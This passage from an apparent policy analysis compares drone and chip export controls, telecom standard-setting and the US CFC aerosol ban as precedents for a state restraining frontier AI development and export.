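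Other countries supplied armed drones to buyers the United States turned away. China, which is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, had delivered 282 combat drones to 17 countries in about a decade, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures that Al Jazeera reported in 2023. The United States had delivered 12 in the same period, all to Britain and France. Jordan bought Chinese drones after Washington refused its request, though it put them up for sale a few years later. Turkey is a member of the regime, but its best-known armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kilograms, which is below the payload threshold for the regime's strictest controls. More than 30 countries have bought the TB2.

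Turkey's drone industry grew partly because Turkey could not buy the American armed drones it wanted. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2020, when Canada stopped exporting the cameras that Turkey's TB2 drone used to find targets. The Turkish company Aselsan supplied its own camera instead, and Turkey soon no longer needed Canada's.

The United States tried to limit its own exports of armed drones and to write rules for the wider trade. In 2016 it sponsored a short declaration on their responsible export and use. The text matched American preferences, and more than 50 governments signed it. But China and Israel, two of the leading exporters, did not, and plans for more detailed standards stalled.

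Washington then loosened its own restrictions step by step:

- In 2015 the Obama administration said it would consider exports of armed drones case by case.
- In 2018 the Trump administration let manufacturers sell them directly to foreign governments. It also asked the regime's other members to relax the limits for slower drones, but they decide by consensus and did not agree.
- In July 2020 it announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to a less restricted category, even if they exceeded the range and payload limits.
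- In January 2025 the Biden administration gave officials more freedom to approve exports to trusted partners.
- In September 2025 the second Trump administration decided to review large drones as if they were military aircraft instead of missiles.

The United States had helped write the regime's rules but could not get them changed when they became inconvenient. It could only reinterpret them, and any other member may now do the same. Its years of restraint had not visibly won over the members who refused the amendment. But some of the buyers it turned away would have misused armed drones, and China would have won some of the sales anyway because its prices were lower.

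### Chips: why allies followed

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Two important foreign suppliers joined within a year. In July 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and in September the Netherlands introduced controls on some of the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Neither government named China in its rules.

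Export controls could make a difference because so few companies supply advanced AI chips and the machines needed to make them. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use product on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet machines that only ASML sells. The Netherlands stopped ASML from shipping those machines to China in 2019, after the first Trump administration pressed it to.

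In the 2022 rules, the United States also asserted control over certain foreign chips made with American software or equipment. Reagan had tried something similar with the Soviet pipeline, but in 2022 a chipmaker that defied Washington risked losing tools and software it could not buy elsewhere. An earlier rule of this kind had already forced TSMC to stop making chips for Huawei.

American control was not complete. Chinese chipmakers could have replaced some American equipment with products from Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML's older machines can still make fairly advanced chips. If Japan and the Netherlands had stayed out, American toolmakers would have lost business to Japanese and Dutch competitors, and China would have lost much less. Washington could therefore start alone but needed a few allies to continue. Chinese companies had time to stock up before those allies joined, and China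 still provided over a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

The controls appear to have held back Chinese chip production more than Chinese AI models. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that the best American-designed AI chips were around four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that companies probably made about a hundred times as many of the American-designed chips. Chhabra is Anthropic's head of national security and was arguing for tighter controls, but the first figure draws on testimony by American officials, who had less reason than Anthropic to favour tighter controls.

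American policy has since changed direction several times. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, and its successor announced that May that it would not enforce the new requirements, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began deciding case by case (BIS, 2026). Nvidia routed the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said the head of the bureau had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

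The United States tightened its policy again in November 2026. Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced chips had still been able to rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for chips going to foreign data centres that could provide substantial computing capacity to Chinese companies. It also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips will be diverted, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Without special approval, a data centre may use at most 12 million units of processing performance for restricted customers. An H200 scores just under 16,000 on this measure, so the cap amounts to about 760 H200s,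 far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

Two days earlier, Nvidia had said it would stop selling H200s in China, as reported in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). It still had American permission to sell them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The decision followed the departure of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had argued for years against giving up the Chinese market.

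These reversals may make it harder to persuade allies to maintain their controls. The Dutch government can reasonably ask why ASML should turn away Chinese orders for machines while Washington collects a tariff on chips. Even so, Japan and the Netherlands kept their controls when the United States relaxed its own in January 2026. They may have their own concerns about China, or may not want to provoke Washington.

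### How substitutes change a supplier's influence

In all four cases the United States gave up only sales, could resume them whenever it chose, and was present when governments discussed common rules. Because these conditions were the same each time, they cannot explain why the results differed. But the cases differed greatly in whether substitutes were available. Programmers in dozens of countries could write strong encryption. Europeans could build satellites, and China and Turkey could soon build adequate drones, but nobody outside a few allied countries could make the most advanced chips.

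Under the Nash rule, withholding a product can strengthen or weaken the supplier's bargaining position, depending on whether the buyer has a good substitute. Suppose the United States and a buyer each have a payoff of 30 without a deal, which includes trade in a product worth 4 to the United States and 20 to the buyer. If the United States withholds the product and the buyer has no substitute, their payoffs without a deal fall to 26 and 10, and the US share of a deal worth 100 rises from 50 to 58. If the buyer can instead buy a substitute worth 17, it loses only 3, so the payoffs without a deal are 26 and 27, and the US share falls slightly, from 50 to 49.5.

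Withholding a product also gives B, and everyone who fears being cut off next, a reason to develop a substitute. If that takes B five years, A has five years to get an agreement. The effect of withholding is easier to see with Turkish cameras than with Chinese chips, because China was spending heavily on its chip industry well before 2022. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers more customers at home but denied them the best tools, so it is hard to say whether the controls brought China closer to self-sufficiency.

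Suppliers also agree more easily when few foreign substitutes are available. Washington needed the cooperation of only two other governments to restrict most of the important chipmaking equipment. It needed 32 others to restrict encryption, plus non-members such as Israel, and any one of them could profit by selling what the others restricted. Allies may sign an agreement even when substitutes are plentiful, as they did in 1998, but they are less likely to keep to it once their companies see competitors filling the orders.

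Four cases are not many, and they all involve the United States, which has unusual power over its allies. Japan and the Netherlands rely on American protection, which must have affected their decision on chips. But the United States had the same power in the 1990s and could not maintain its restrictions on encryption, so power alone does not seem to be enough.

### How quickly others could replace American AI

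A state that restricts frontier AI could deny foreigners models, the chips that run them, or cloud services that rent out computing power. These differ greatly in how easily foreigners could get them from other countries.

For models, the best measure is how far the leading Chinese ones trail the American frontier. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. On this index, American companies built every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

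The American government reached a similar figure, a gap of about eight months, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by May 2026. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) gave several models tasks in five fields, including software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. It scored them with a method from exam design that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, so solving a hard task counts for more than solving an easy one. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

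The result depends heavily on the tests used. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only about two months. On a well-known set of science questions that CAISI also used, GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent and DeepSeek scored 90 per cent. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, they scored 78 and 44 per cent. Developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen, so the private test is probably the better guide to what a customer would lose by switching to DeepSeek.

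This is also a reason to be careful with the much smaller gaps in news reports. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a performance gap of 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. These percentages can't be converted into months, and they shrink automatically when the best models have little left to gain on a test.

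Assessments of the American lead in AI can change quickly, as they did after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" that lead, after it beat the best American models in one kind of coding test. It ranked third in the world on a broader index that month. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September, behind newer models from four American companies. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the latest frontier models at cyber tasks such as developing exploits, which turn software flaws into working attacks.

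The evidence suggests that Chinese companies could replace most of what a foreign customer gets from American models almost at once, and the rest within four to nine months. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 could already do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them, so a buyer who has one no longer depends on the seller. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months, according to Epoch AI (2026).

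American models therefore look more like drones than like advanced chips. If Washington refused to sell them to countries without safety laws of their own, most of those countries could get models from China instead. The refusal would matter most for the few abilities in which the latest models are far ahead, such as finding software flaws, which are also the abilities governments most want to have or control. A middle power has even less to withhold. If France restricted exports of Mistral's models, buyers could immediately switch to better ones.

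Chips are much harder to replace. Chinese companies make AI chips, but if Chhabra's figures are roughly right, they cannot make nearly enough to supply China's own laboratories, let alone Brazil's or Indonesia's. Building an alternative to ASML's machines is likely to take years. Cloud services depend on chips, so a Chinese cloud company could offer a foreign customer a good model but would struggle to offer as much computing power as an American company could. The countries newly covered by the November rule will presumably want other suppliers but will have trouble finding any for now.

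If the United States halted AI development, foreign customers could keep using existing American models, as they could not under an export ban, but they would lose the next generation. If Chinese laboratories kept up their pace, they would match the stalled American frontier in about eight months and then pass it. They might take longer if they rely on imitating American models, as Chhabra and American officials say they do. Persuading one or two Chinese laboratories to stop would not help much, because China has a changing group of dozens of strong developers, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, while the United States has three leading ones.

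If the United States halted frontier AI development at home, its control over chips would outlast its lead in models, because the halt would not help other countries build ASML's chipmaking machines. Washington could still slow Chinese laboratories by limiting their computing power, and could offer to relax the limits in return for restraint. Amodei's proposal to combine slower development with tighter chip controls therefore makes more sense as a use of this leverage than as a signal of fear. It would require continued help from the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies would lose Chinese sales. Those governments might find the losses easier to justify if the United States were also restraining its own laboratories, but they might wonder why their companies should protect an American lead that Washington had decided not to use.

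## Telecom standards: how markets, patents and attendance shape the rules

Phones from different makers can call each other because companies and governments have agreed on technical standards, which fix details such as how a phone encodes speech and contacts the nearest mast. Countries compete to influence these international rules. Most of the cases below do not involve restraint, but they show what can give a state a say besides the ability to refuse. The exception came in 2019, when the United States restricted what its companies could share with Huawei, and some American engineers stopped speaking in the meetings where companies were writing 5G standards.

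### How companies write a standard

*Technology Standards* (Hart, 2008) describes three ways a standard can emerge. A product can win so many customers that competitors copy it, companies can negotiate in a private organisation, or a government can impose its choice. For mobile phones, the most important private organisation is the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP). Standards bodies from Europe, North America, Japan and South Korea founded it in 1998, and Chinese and Indian bodies joined later.

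A company that wants its technology in a 3GPP standard goes through several steps:

1. It joins one of the regional bodies, which lets it join 3GPP, and sends engineers to the working groups.
2. The engineers submit technical documents, known as contributions, that propose solutions. A proposal needs the support of four members before a group will consider it, according to a think-tank report, ITIF's *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape and How It Impacts U.S. Strategy* (2021).
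3. The working group evaluates and discusses the proposal, as PYMNTS (2024) explains, and often changes it. The chair decides whether the members have reached a consensus. Formal votes on technical questions are rare.
4. If the finished standard relies on an invention that the company has patented, anyone who makes a compatible phone needs a licence. Such patents are known as standard-essential.

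ITIF cites estimates of patent royalties of up to $16.25 per handset for the American company Qualcomm, $5 for Sweden's Ericsson and $2.50 for Huawei. Licensing 5G patents was a $15 billion market by 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race*.

Attendance matters too, because a company that sends nobody to meetings has little influence, however good its technology. A member that misses three meetings in a row loses its vote and regains it only at the second meeting it attends afterwards. Members also elect the chairs, and a candidate needs 71 per cent of the votes to win in the first round, according to *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023).

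In 2016, 3GPP had to choose a method for correcting errors in 5G signals. Qualcomm and many others favoured one family of codes, while Huawei and most Chinese companies favoured another. The working group adopted Qualcomm's choice for user data and Huawei's for the signals that manage the connection. Neither side seriously considered leaving, because a phone that worked on only half the world's networks would have been worth much less to both.

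### A contest over which rule to adopt

Hart notes that economists treat standard-setting as a coordination game. Each side may gain more from one standard than from another, but all lose if none emerges. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| Outcome | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt A's standard | 60 | 40 |
| Both adopt B's standard | 40 | 60 |
| Each keeps its own | 20 | 20 |

Both states would rather accept the other's standard than end up with separate ones. But suppose A's home market is so big that its companies can prosper on their own standard, which raises A's payoff in the last row to 50. A will then refuse B's standard, while B still prefers A's standard to separate ones, so both adopt A's. A big market improves a state's disagreement payoff even if its engineers are no better than anyone else's.

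Krasner made a similar argument in 1991. Scholars of international cooperation had mostly studied problems like pollution, where everyone is tempted to leave the effort to others, and had concluded that better information and institutions would help. Krasner replied that information and institutions did not settle disputes over communications, where any of several rules would be better for everyone than no rule. He argued that the distribution of power decided which rule states adopted, and that the rules changed when power shifted.

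His argument explains why states agreed on how to share radio frequencies. Two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so even a superpower needs its neighbours to cooperate. This gave weaker states some leverage. In 1988, governments agreed to reserve at least one position in orbit for every country's communications satellites, as developing countries had demanded.

Krasner found no such agreement where power was lopsided and states disagreed about basic principles. One example was cross-border radio, where Western governments believed information should flow freely, while Soviet-bloc governments claimed a right to decide what their citizens heard. The Western stations needed nobody's permission to broadcast, so they had little reason to accept a rule that required it. Soviet jammers blocked many of the programmes, but never all.

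The other example was remote sensing, or observing the earth from satellites. Many developing countries wanted a say over images that might reveal their crops and minerals. The United States could take the pictures anyway and favoured open access. In 1986 the UN General Assembly adopted non-binding principles under which the states with satellites gave up almost nothing. The principles let countries photograph one another without consent and promised the photographed country access to the data at a reasonable cost.

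### Why Europe's phones spread and Japan's did not

In the early 1980s, Western Europe had several incompatible mobile networks. European telephone authorities set up a group in 1982 to design a common digital system, which became GSM. France and Germany preferred a different design from most of the other countries, but accepted the majority's choice in 1987. That September, operators from 13 countries promised to open GSM networks in 1991. The European Community had already told its members to reserve the same frequencies for these networks.

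Manufacturers could now count on a large market before anyone had sold a phone. As production rose, equipment became cheaper, which attracted operators in Australia, Asia and Africa and lowered prices further. By the mid-2000s, GSM and its successors served about three-quarters of the world's mobile subscribers. The United States let several systems compete, as Hart recounts, so foreign operators had no single American standard to copy.

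Europe had no overwhelming technical lead. Qualcomm's rival system, CDMA, used the airwaves more efficiently, and Europe later adopted its central idea for 3G. Another American company, Motorola, owned more of the essential GSM patents than any European company, so Europe got the standard it wanted but had to share the profits. Motorola licensed its patents mainly in exchange for other companies' patents, which helped keep newcomers out. *From 2G TO 3G* cites the licensing difficulties of the mid-1990s as a reason the industry tried to create a common patent scheme for 3G.

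Japan's industry was more advanced in several respects. Its national telephone company opened the first commercial cellular network in 1979, and Japanese customers were using the internet on their phones by 1999, years before most Europeans. But Japan introduced its digital standard in 1993 without foreign partners, and no other country adopted it. Japanese manufacturers designed phones for a demanding home market and sold few abroad. ITIF relates this to the "Galapagos syndrome", named after the islands where species evolved in isolation.

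Japan's engineers had been capable all along, but the country did much better when it looked for allies with customers in other countries. For 3G, its largest operator, NTT DoCoMo, worked with Ericsson and Nokia on a radio system that Europe also chose in 1998. *Standards and Intellectual Property Rights in the Age of Global Communication* explains that the founders of 3GPP, two of them Japanese, agreed to combine new radio technology with an updated version of GSM's core network. DoCoMo opened the first large 3G network using the shared design in 2001.

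In television, a head start gave Japan influence only until others found a better technology. Japan was first to develop high-definition television, and the American film industry initially supported its analogue standard. According to Hart, the United States then switched to a digital approach, Europe did the same with an incompatible system, and Japan kept its analogue standard too long before following.

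The European governments also restrained themselves in a sense, since each gave up the chance to promote a national system. But they did so together, on a fixed timetable, and all of them attended the negotiations. GSM is therefore better evidence for early agreement among partners than for going first alone.

### China changes its approach

China first tried to use its domestic market to impose its standards. In 2003 it announced that Wi-Fi equipment sold in the country would have to use a Chinese security standard called WAPI. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with selected Chinese companies to get the secret encryption method. Intel said it would stop selling Wi-Fi chips in China, and American officials treated the rule as a trade barrier. China suspended the requirement in April 2004. Two years later, WAPI lost an international vote to a rival standard from IEEE, an engineers'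 association based in America. China later got many phone makers to include WAPI in handsets for the Chinese market, but it was little used elsewhere.

China's 3G standard, TD-SCDMA, had more international recognition, but that did not create demand for it. The Chinese company Datang developed it with help from Siemens, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, accepted it as one of several 3G standards in 2000. China issued 3G licences only in 2009, more than seven years after DoCoMo's launch, partly to give TD-SCDMA time to mature. Even then, it assigned the standard to one operator and let the other two use Western ones. Hardly any foreign operators adopted TD-SCDMA.

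WAPI and TD-SCDMA show the limits of market size. China had hundreds of millions of mobile subscribers, but foreign companies already had cheaper and better-tested equipment, and Chinese companies also wanted to export. In the table's terms, China's payoff from keeping its own standard was lower than its population suggested.

For 4G, China used both versions of the global standard, one of which it had strongly promoted. Operators in India and elsewhere also used that version, but the experts Nanni interviewed for *Rising China and the Global Internet* thought it had done little to spread Chinese technology. For 5G, China aimed to shape a single global standard. A senior Huawei engineer told Nanni that having several 3G standards had hurt the market and Huawei's interests. In *The 'China' question in mobile Internet standard-making* (2021), Nanni concludes that China's influence within existing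 organisations grew as the country became stronger, but did not necessarily change their rules.

### Counting influence in 5G

The most common figures suggest that Huawei became the leading company in 5G, but its lead over Ericsson is smaller among approved contributions. By 2019 Huawei had submitted 19,473 contributions to 3GPP, 29 per cent more than Ericsson's 15,072, according to IPlytics data cited by ITIF. 3GPP had approved 30 per cent of Huawei's contributions and 34 per cent of Ericsson's, or about 5,800 and 5,100, which reduces the lead to 14 per cent. These totals give a contribution that corrects a sentence the same weight as one that introduces a new technology.

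Patent counts are also hard to interpret. Depending on the method, analysts have put Huawei, Samsung, Qualcomm, Ericsson or Nokia first. Companies themselves declare which patents they consider essential, and may file many minor ones. *Development of 5G* (2022), a journal article, criticises reports on 5G for relying mainly on patents and neglecting scientific publications and contributions to standards.

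Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, compiled 310,685 attendance records from 3GPP and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. They examined whether people became chairs because of their own qualifications or because of their employer. Experience and expertise mattered most in both organisations. Working for a leading company also helped at the IETF, where people officially take part as individuals, but had no significant effect at 3GPP, where they represent their employers. The researchers' centre received money from Qualcomm and Intel, although the result does not obviously favour either company.

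*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* finds that Westerners were still a large majority at 3GPP, the IETF and the main Wi-Fi group. In all three, Chinese people made up a much smaller share of chairs than of attendees. But Huawei sent more people to each than any other company did, and it had hired far more people with experience of such meetings than its rivals had. Since experience is the best predictor of becoming a chair, Huawei could expect more posts later. China has gained leadership positions faster in the general standards bodies ISO and IEC, where the number it holds on technical committees has increased between five and 17 times, according to the United States Studies Centre.

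None of these counts shows whether a standard would have been different if a particular country had not taken part. They also blur the distinction between countries and companies. In 2021, American companies had 40 memberships in 3GPP through the European body, and Chinese companies had 10. An engineer may be a citizen of one country, work for a company from another and disagree with both governments.

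Governments can sometimes pressure companies to vote together. Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, at first supported Qualcomm's error-correcting code in 2016, and in 2018 people in China attacked the company online as unpatriotic. ITIF treats the episode as anecdotal evidence that Chinese companies may coordinate their votes. Still, none of the experts Nanni interviewed could name a procedure that Chinese participants had challenged or changed.

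### When American engineers went quiet

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List, which names organisations it considers a security risk. American companies then needed a licence to send Huawei most goods, software and technology covered by American export rules. Technology can include information an engineer explains aloud, so a discussion in a standards working group might have broken the law.

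The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) reports that, within a week of the listing, the department temporarily allowed exchanges that were necessary for 5G standards. In August it removed this permission because it thought existing rules already allowed enough. It posted an explanation on its website but later withdrew it. For a short time in 2019, 3GPP chairs had to read out a statement about American export rules at the start of meetings.

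Many company lawyers evidently preferred that their engineers stay silent. In May 2020, *US Commerce Department said to be drafting rule*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, cited industry and government officials who said that Huawei had gained a stronger voice while American engineers held back from taking part. The following month, the Commerce Department let companies share certain low-level technology with Huawei when working on a standard.

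This did not solve the problem. Most of the 22 comments the department received said companies were still uncertain, because the exemption covered only Huawei and its affiliates. Companies did not always know which other participants were on the list. The department extended the exemption to every listed organisation in September 2022, but it had meanwhile added hundreds of organisations under other provisions that the exemption did not cover. In July 2024 it removed most standards-related exchanges from the export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, which explains the change, acknowledges that American companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, and that these bodies had begun to see the United States as a less suitable place to meet.

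It is unclear how much influence the United States lost. Companies that wanted looser rules had a reason to exaggerate, and nobody has identified a 5G clause that came out differently because an American stayed silent. 3GPP had finished the first full version of 5G in 2018, before the listing, and Huawei was already a leading contributor. But the department was criticising the effects of its own policy, which makes its account more credible than an industry complaint alone.

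The rule was meant to restrict Huawei, but Huawei's engineers could keep making proposals while some of their American counterparts could not safely respond. The United States lost part of its presence at standards meetings, though it kept its technology, its market and Qualcomm's patents. It could change the rule whenever it wanted, but it took five years to remove the obstacle completely.

### Would AI safety rules work the same way?

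These cases give some support to the authority claim's assumption that a state can influence rules without the best technology. Europe did so through a coordinated market. Huawei's engineers gained influence partly by attending standards meetings, though they also had strong technology by the time of 5G. Japan's early isolation counts against the forfeiture claim, because Japan had a technical lead but little say until it found partners. An American lead in AI might likewise bring less influence than its supporters expect if the United States has no partners.

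But all of this depends on everyone wanting a common standard, and a state may prefer to have no common rule on AI. Suppose A in the table expects to win an AI race and values the absence of a rule at 70. It will then refuse both its own version and B's, and neither attendance nor market coordination will settle the matter. Speaker Johnson's rejection of a transnational AI agency sounds more like this than like a preference for a different agency. Hart notes that companies sometimes reject standards too, because the technology is changing quickly and they do not want to freeze it. AI developers could reasonably make the same objection.

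Telecom standards, unlike limits on AI development, also mostly enforce themselves. A manufacturer gains nothing by secretly breaking a phone standard, since its phones would fail to connect. But an AI company that secretly exceeded a limit on training could end up with a better model, so a rule that limits AI development needs inspections of some kind, as nuclear safeguards do.

Some AI rules resemble telecom standards. Companies that sell in many countries would rather run one set of safety tests than twenty, and governments can compare test results only if laboratories measure the same things in the same way. Formats for reporting accidents, methods for counting computing operations and the technical standards under the EU's AI Act raise similar issues. Rivals may well be able to agree on such matters. *Interrogating the standardisation of surveillance in 5G amid US–China competition*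 (2024) finds that the rivalry between China and the West did not show up in 3GPP's work on wiretapping standards, presumably because police forces everywhere want to intercept communications.

Limits on frontier development look more like Krasner's example of remote sensing. A few states have the capability, others want some control over how they use it, and the two groups disagree about principles. Remote sensing gives little reason to hope that a more equal distribution of power would help, or that a leader could bring an agreement closer by slowing down. France launched its own commercial imaging satellite in 1986 and India had one in orbit two years later, but both became sellers of images and did not push for tight restrictions. If more countries acquire frontier AI developers, some of those that now want limits may change their minds.

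A state that stops its laboratories from training frontier models can still send engineers to standards meetings, and it can keep its say over technical rules for as long as its experts stay up to date. But a law written with China in mind might also forbid companies to discuss their models, or how they test them, with foreigners. The American experience with Huawei suggests exempting work on safety standards from the start, in terms clear enough for a cautious company lawyer, so that the state's experts can still argue for the rules it wants.

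## Countries that restrained themselves before a treaty

In each of the six cases below, a government restricted itself or its citizens before any international rule existed. These cases are the closest parallels to a state that restrains its AI developers first and negotiates afterwards. The best documented case concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foam, and to clean electronics.

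### The aerosol ban and the warning of 1982

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone shields people from the ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed damage, but American shoppers began to avoid CFC sprays. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using the gases, and other large companies followed (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). In 1977 the federal government announced a ban on most aerosol uses, which took full effect two years later (Resources, *The Chlorofluorocarbon Problem*).

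The ban cost consumers little, because hydrocarbon propellants such as butane were cheaper than CFCs. It hurt producers more. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 per cent of the world market. DuPont, the largest of them, had more factory capacity than it could use, and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade.

In a 1982 chapter in Siebert's volume, Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter warned that its ban on CFC aerosols might also have hurt the United States diplomatically. They estimated that the ban had cut the American share of world CFC emissions from about 50 per cent to roughly 20 per cent, though elsewhere in the chapter they put the new share at a quarter. A quarter seems more likely, because aerosols made up about two-thirds of CFC use in rich countries. If the United States had been emitting 50 units out of 100 and cut two-thirds of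 them, it would have been left with 17 out of 67, or 25 per cent.

With either figure, the United States had already made its cheapest cuts and received very few concessions in return. The cuts it could still offer, such as those in refrigeration and foam, would cost far more. It had also changed from a polluter that others wanted to restrain into something closer to a victim that wanted others to stop. Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter thought it might have to offer other things in exchange for cooperation, such as trade concessions or foreign aid. But they also saw advantages in its position as the largest national market and in the chance that its ban might persuade others by example.

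The American example did have some effect. Almost all the European executives whom the three researchers interviewed thought the American regulators had been too impulsive, yet many of their companies were preparing sprays with less CFC. American manufacturers had shown that the new sprays worked, and Europeans could analyse them in their own laboratories. West German industry agreed to cut its aerosol use by 30 per cent by the end of 1979, and the European Community set a similar target for 1981. Like the followers in the laboratory games, the Europeans moved in the leader's direction, but not nearly as far.

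### Each side proposes what it has already done

Formal talks on the ozone layer began in the early 1980s under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The United States joined Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland in the Toronto Group, which wanted a steep cut in aerosols. The group offered each country a choice of four measures. The European Community defended its own plan in the European Commission's *Third Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985).

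| Proposal | Aerosol use | Other uses | Production capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto Group, option 1 | Cut by 80% | No limit | No limit |
| Toronto Group, option 2 | Ban, with essential uses exempt | No limit | No limit |
| Toronto Group, option 3 | Cut by 70% | No limit | Frozen |
| Toronto Group, option 4 | Total use of CFCs cut by 20% | Included in the total | No limit |
| European Community | Cut by 30% | Cooperation on reducing emissions | Frozen |

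Each side was asking the other to make a new sacrifice while making none itself. The United States had already done what option 2 required. The European Community had already adopted the main parts of its own plan, and its factories were running at about 65 per cent of capacity, so they could increase output by half before the freeze affected them.

The Commission had a good argument against relying on cuts in aerosol use, however. Between 1976 and 1983, the main producers' sales for aerosols fell from 432,000 tonnes a year to 212,000, but their sales for other uses rose from 318,000 to 433,000, which cancelled about half of the reduction. People were buying more refrigerators and foam for reasons that had little to do with the ban, so this was not the offsetting that Hoel's model predicts. But even if aerosol use never increased again, growth of just 3 per cent a year in other uses would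 triple total production before 2030.

The two sides met in Vienna in March 1985 and could not agree. The Toronto Group proposed asking governments to control CFC emissions "especially in aerosols" until they had a protocol (UNEP, *Proposal by Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States*, 1985). A day later, negotiators changed these words to "inter alia in aerosols" and added a mention of controls on production (UNEP, *Revised Draft Resolution on a Protocol Concerning Chlorofluorocarbons*, 1985). The Vienna Convention, adopted that week, committed governments to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical.

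The 1982 warning looked accurate at that point. Six years after its ban took full effect, the United States could not persuade Europe to adopt a similar one, and it had no CFC aerosols of its own left to give up in exchange. But Europe might have refused anyway. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that European policy largely followed the claims of a few chemical companies. His team once found an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

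### How the United States regained its influence

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling by about 40 per cent every spring. The following year the United States made a much more ambitious proposal, under which countries would freeze their use of all the main CFCs and then cut it in stages, eventually by as much as 95 per cent. In the spring of 1987 the chairman of the talks based his draft on this proposal. The State Department's *Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations*, from that May, advised against asking for an aerosol ban again, because other countries might respond with demands about fairness and market shares "in which U.S. has most to lose". American diplomats stopped seeking credit for their country's earlier aerosol ban and instead proposed new cuts that would also apply to American industry.

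Four things made other governments take this proposal seriously:

- **Remaining emissions.** By 1987 the United States was still the largest producer and consumer, with about 30 per cent of the world total. The treaty would take effect once countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, according to a State Department memo. The rest of the world could just about have reached that level without the United States, but only if almost everyone else joined.
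- **Substitutes.** DuPont spent about $70 million on alternatives to CFCs in the late 1970s, according to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. It stopped when the threat of regulation faded and resumed in 1986, the year it came out in favour of international limits.
- **Trade.** Washington wanted to restrict imports from countries that stayed out of the treaty. Reagan's instructions to his negotiators, which the National Security Archive has published, say that no country should profit from refusing to join.
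- **Science.** American agencies led an assessment of the ozone layer by about 150 scientists from several countries. European governments could dispute American policy more easily than a study that the Commission had helped to organise.

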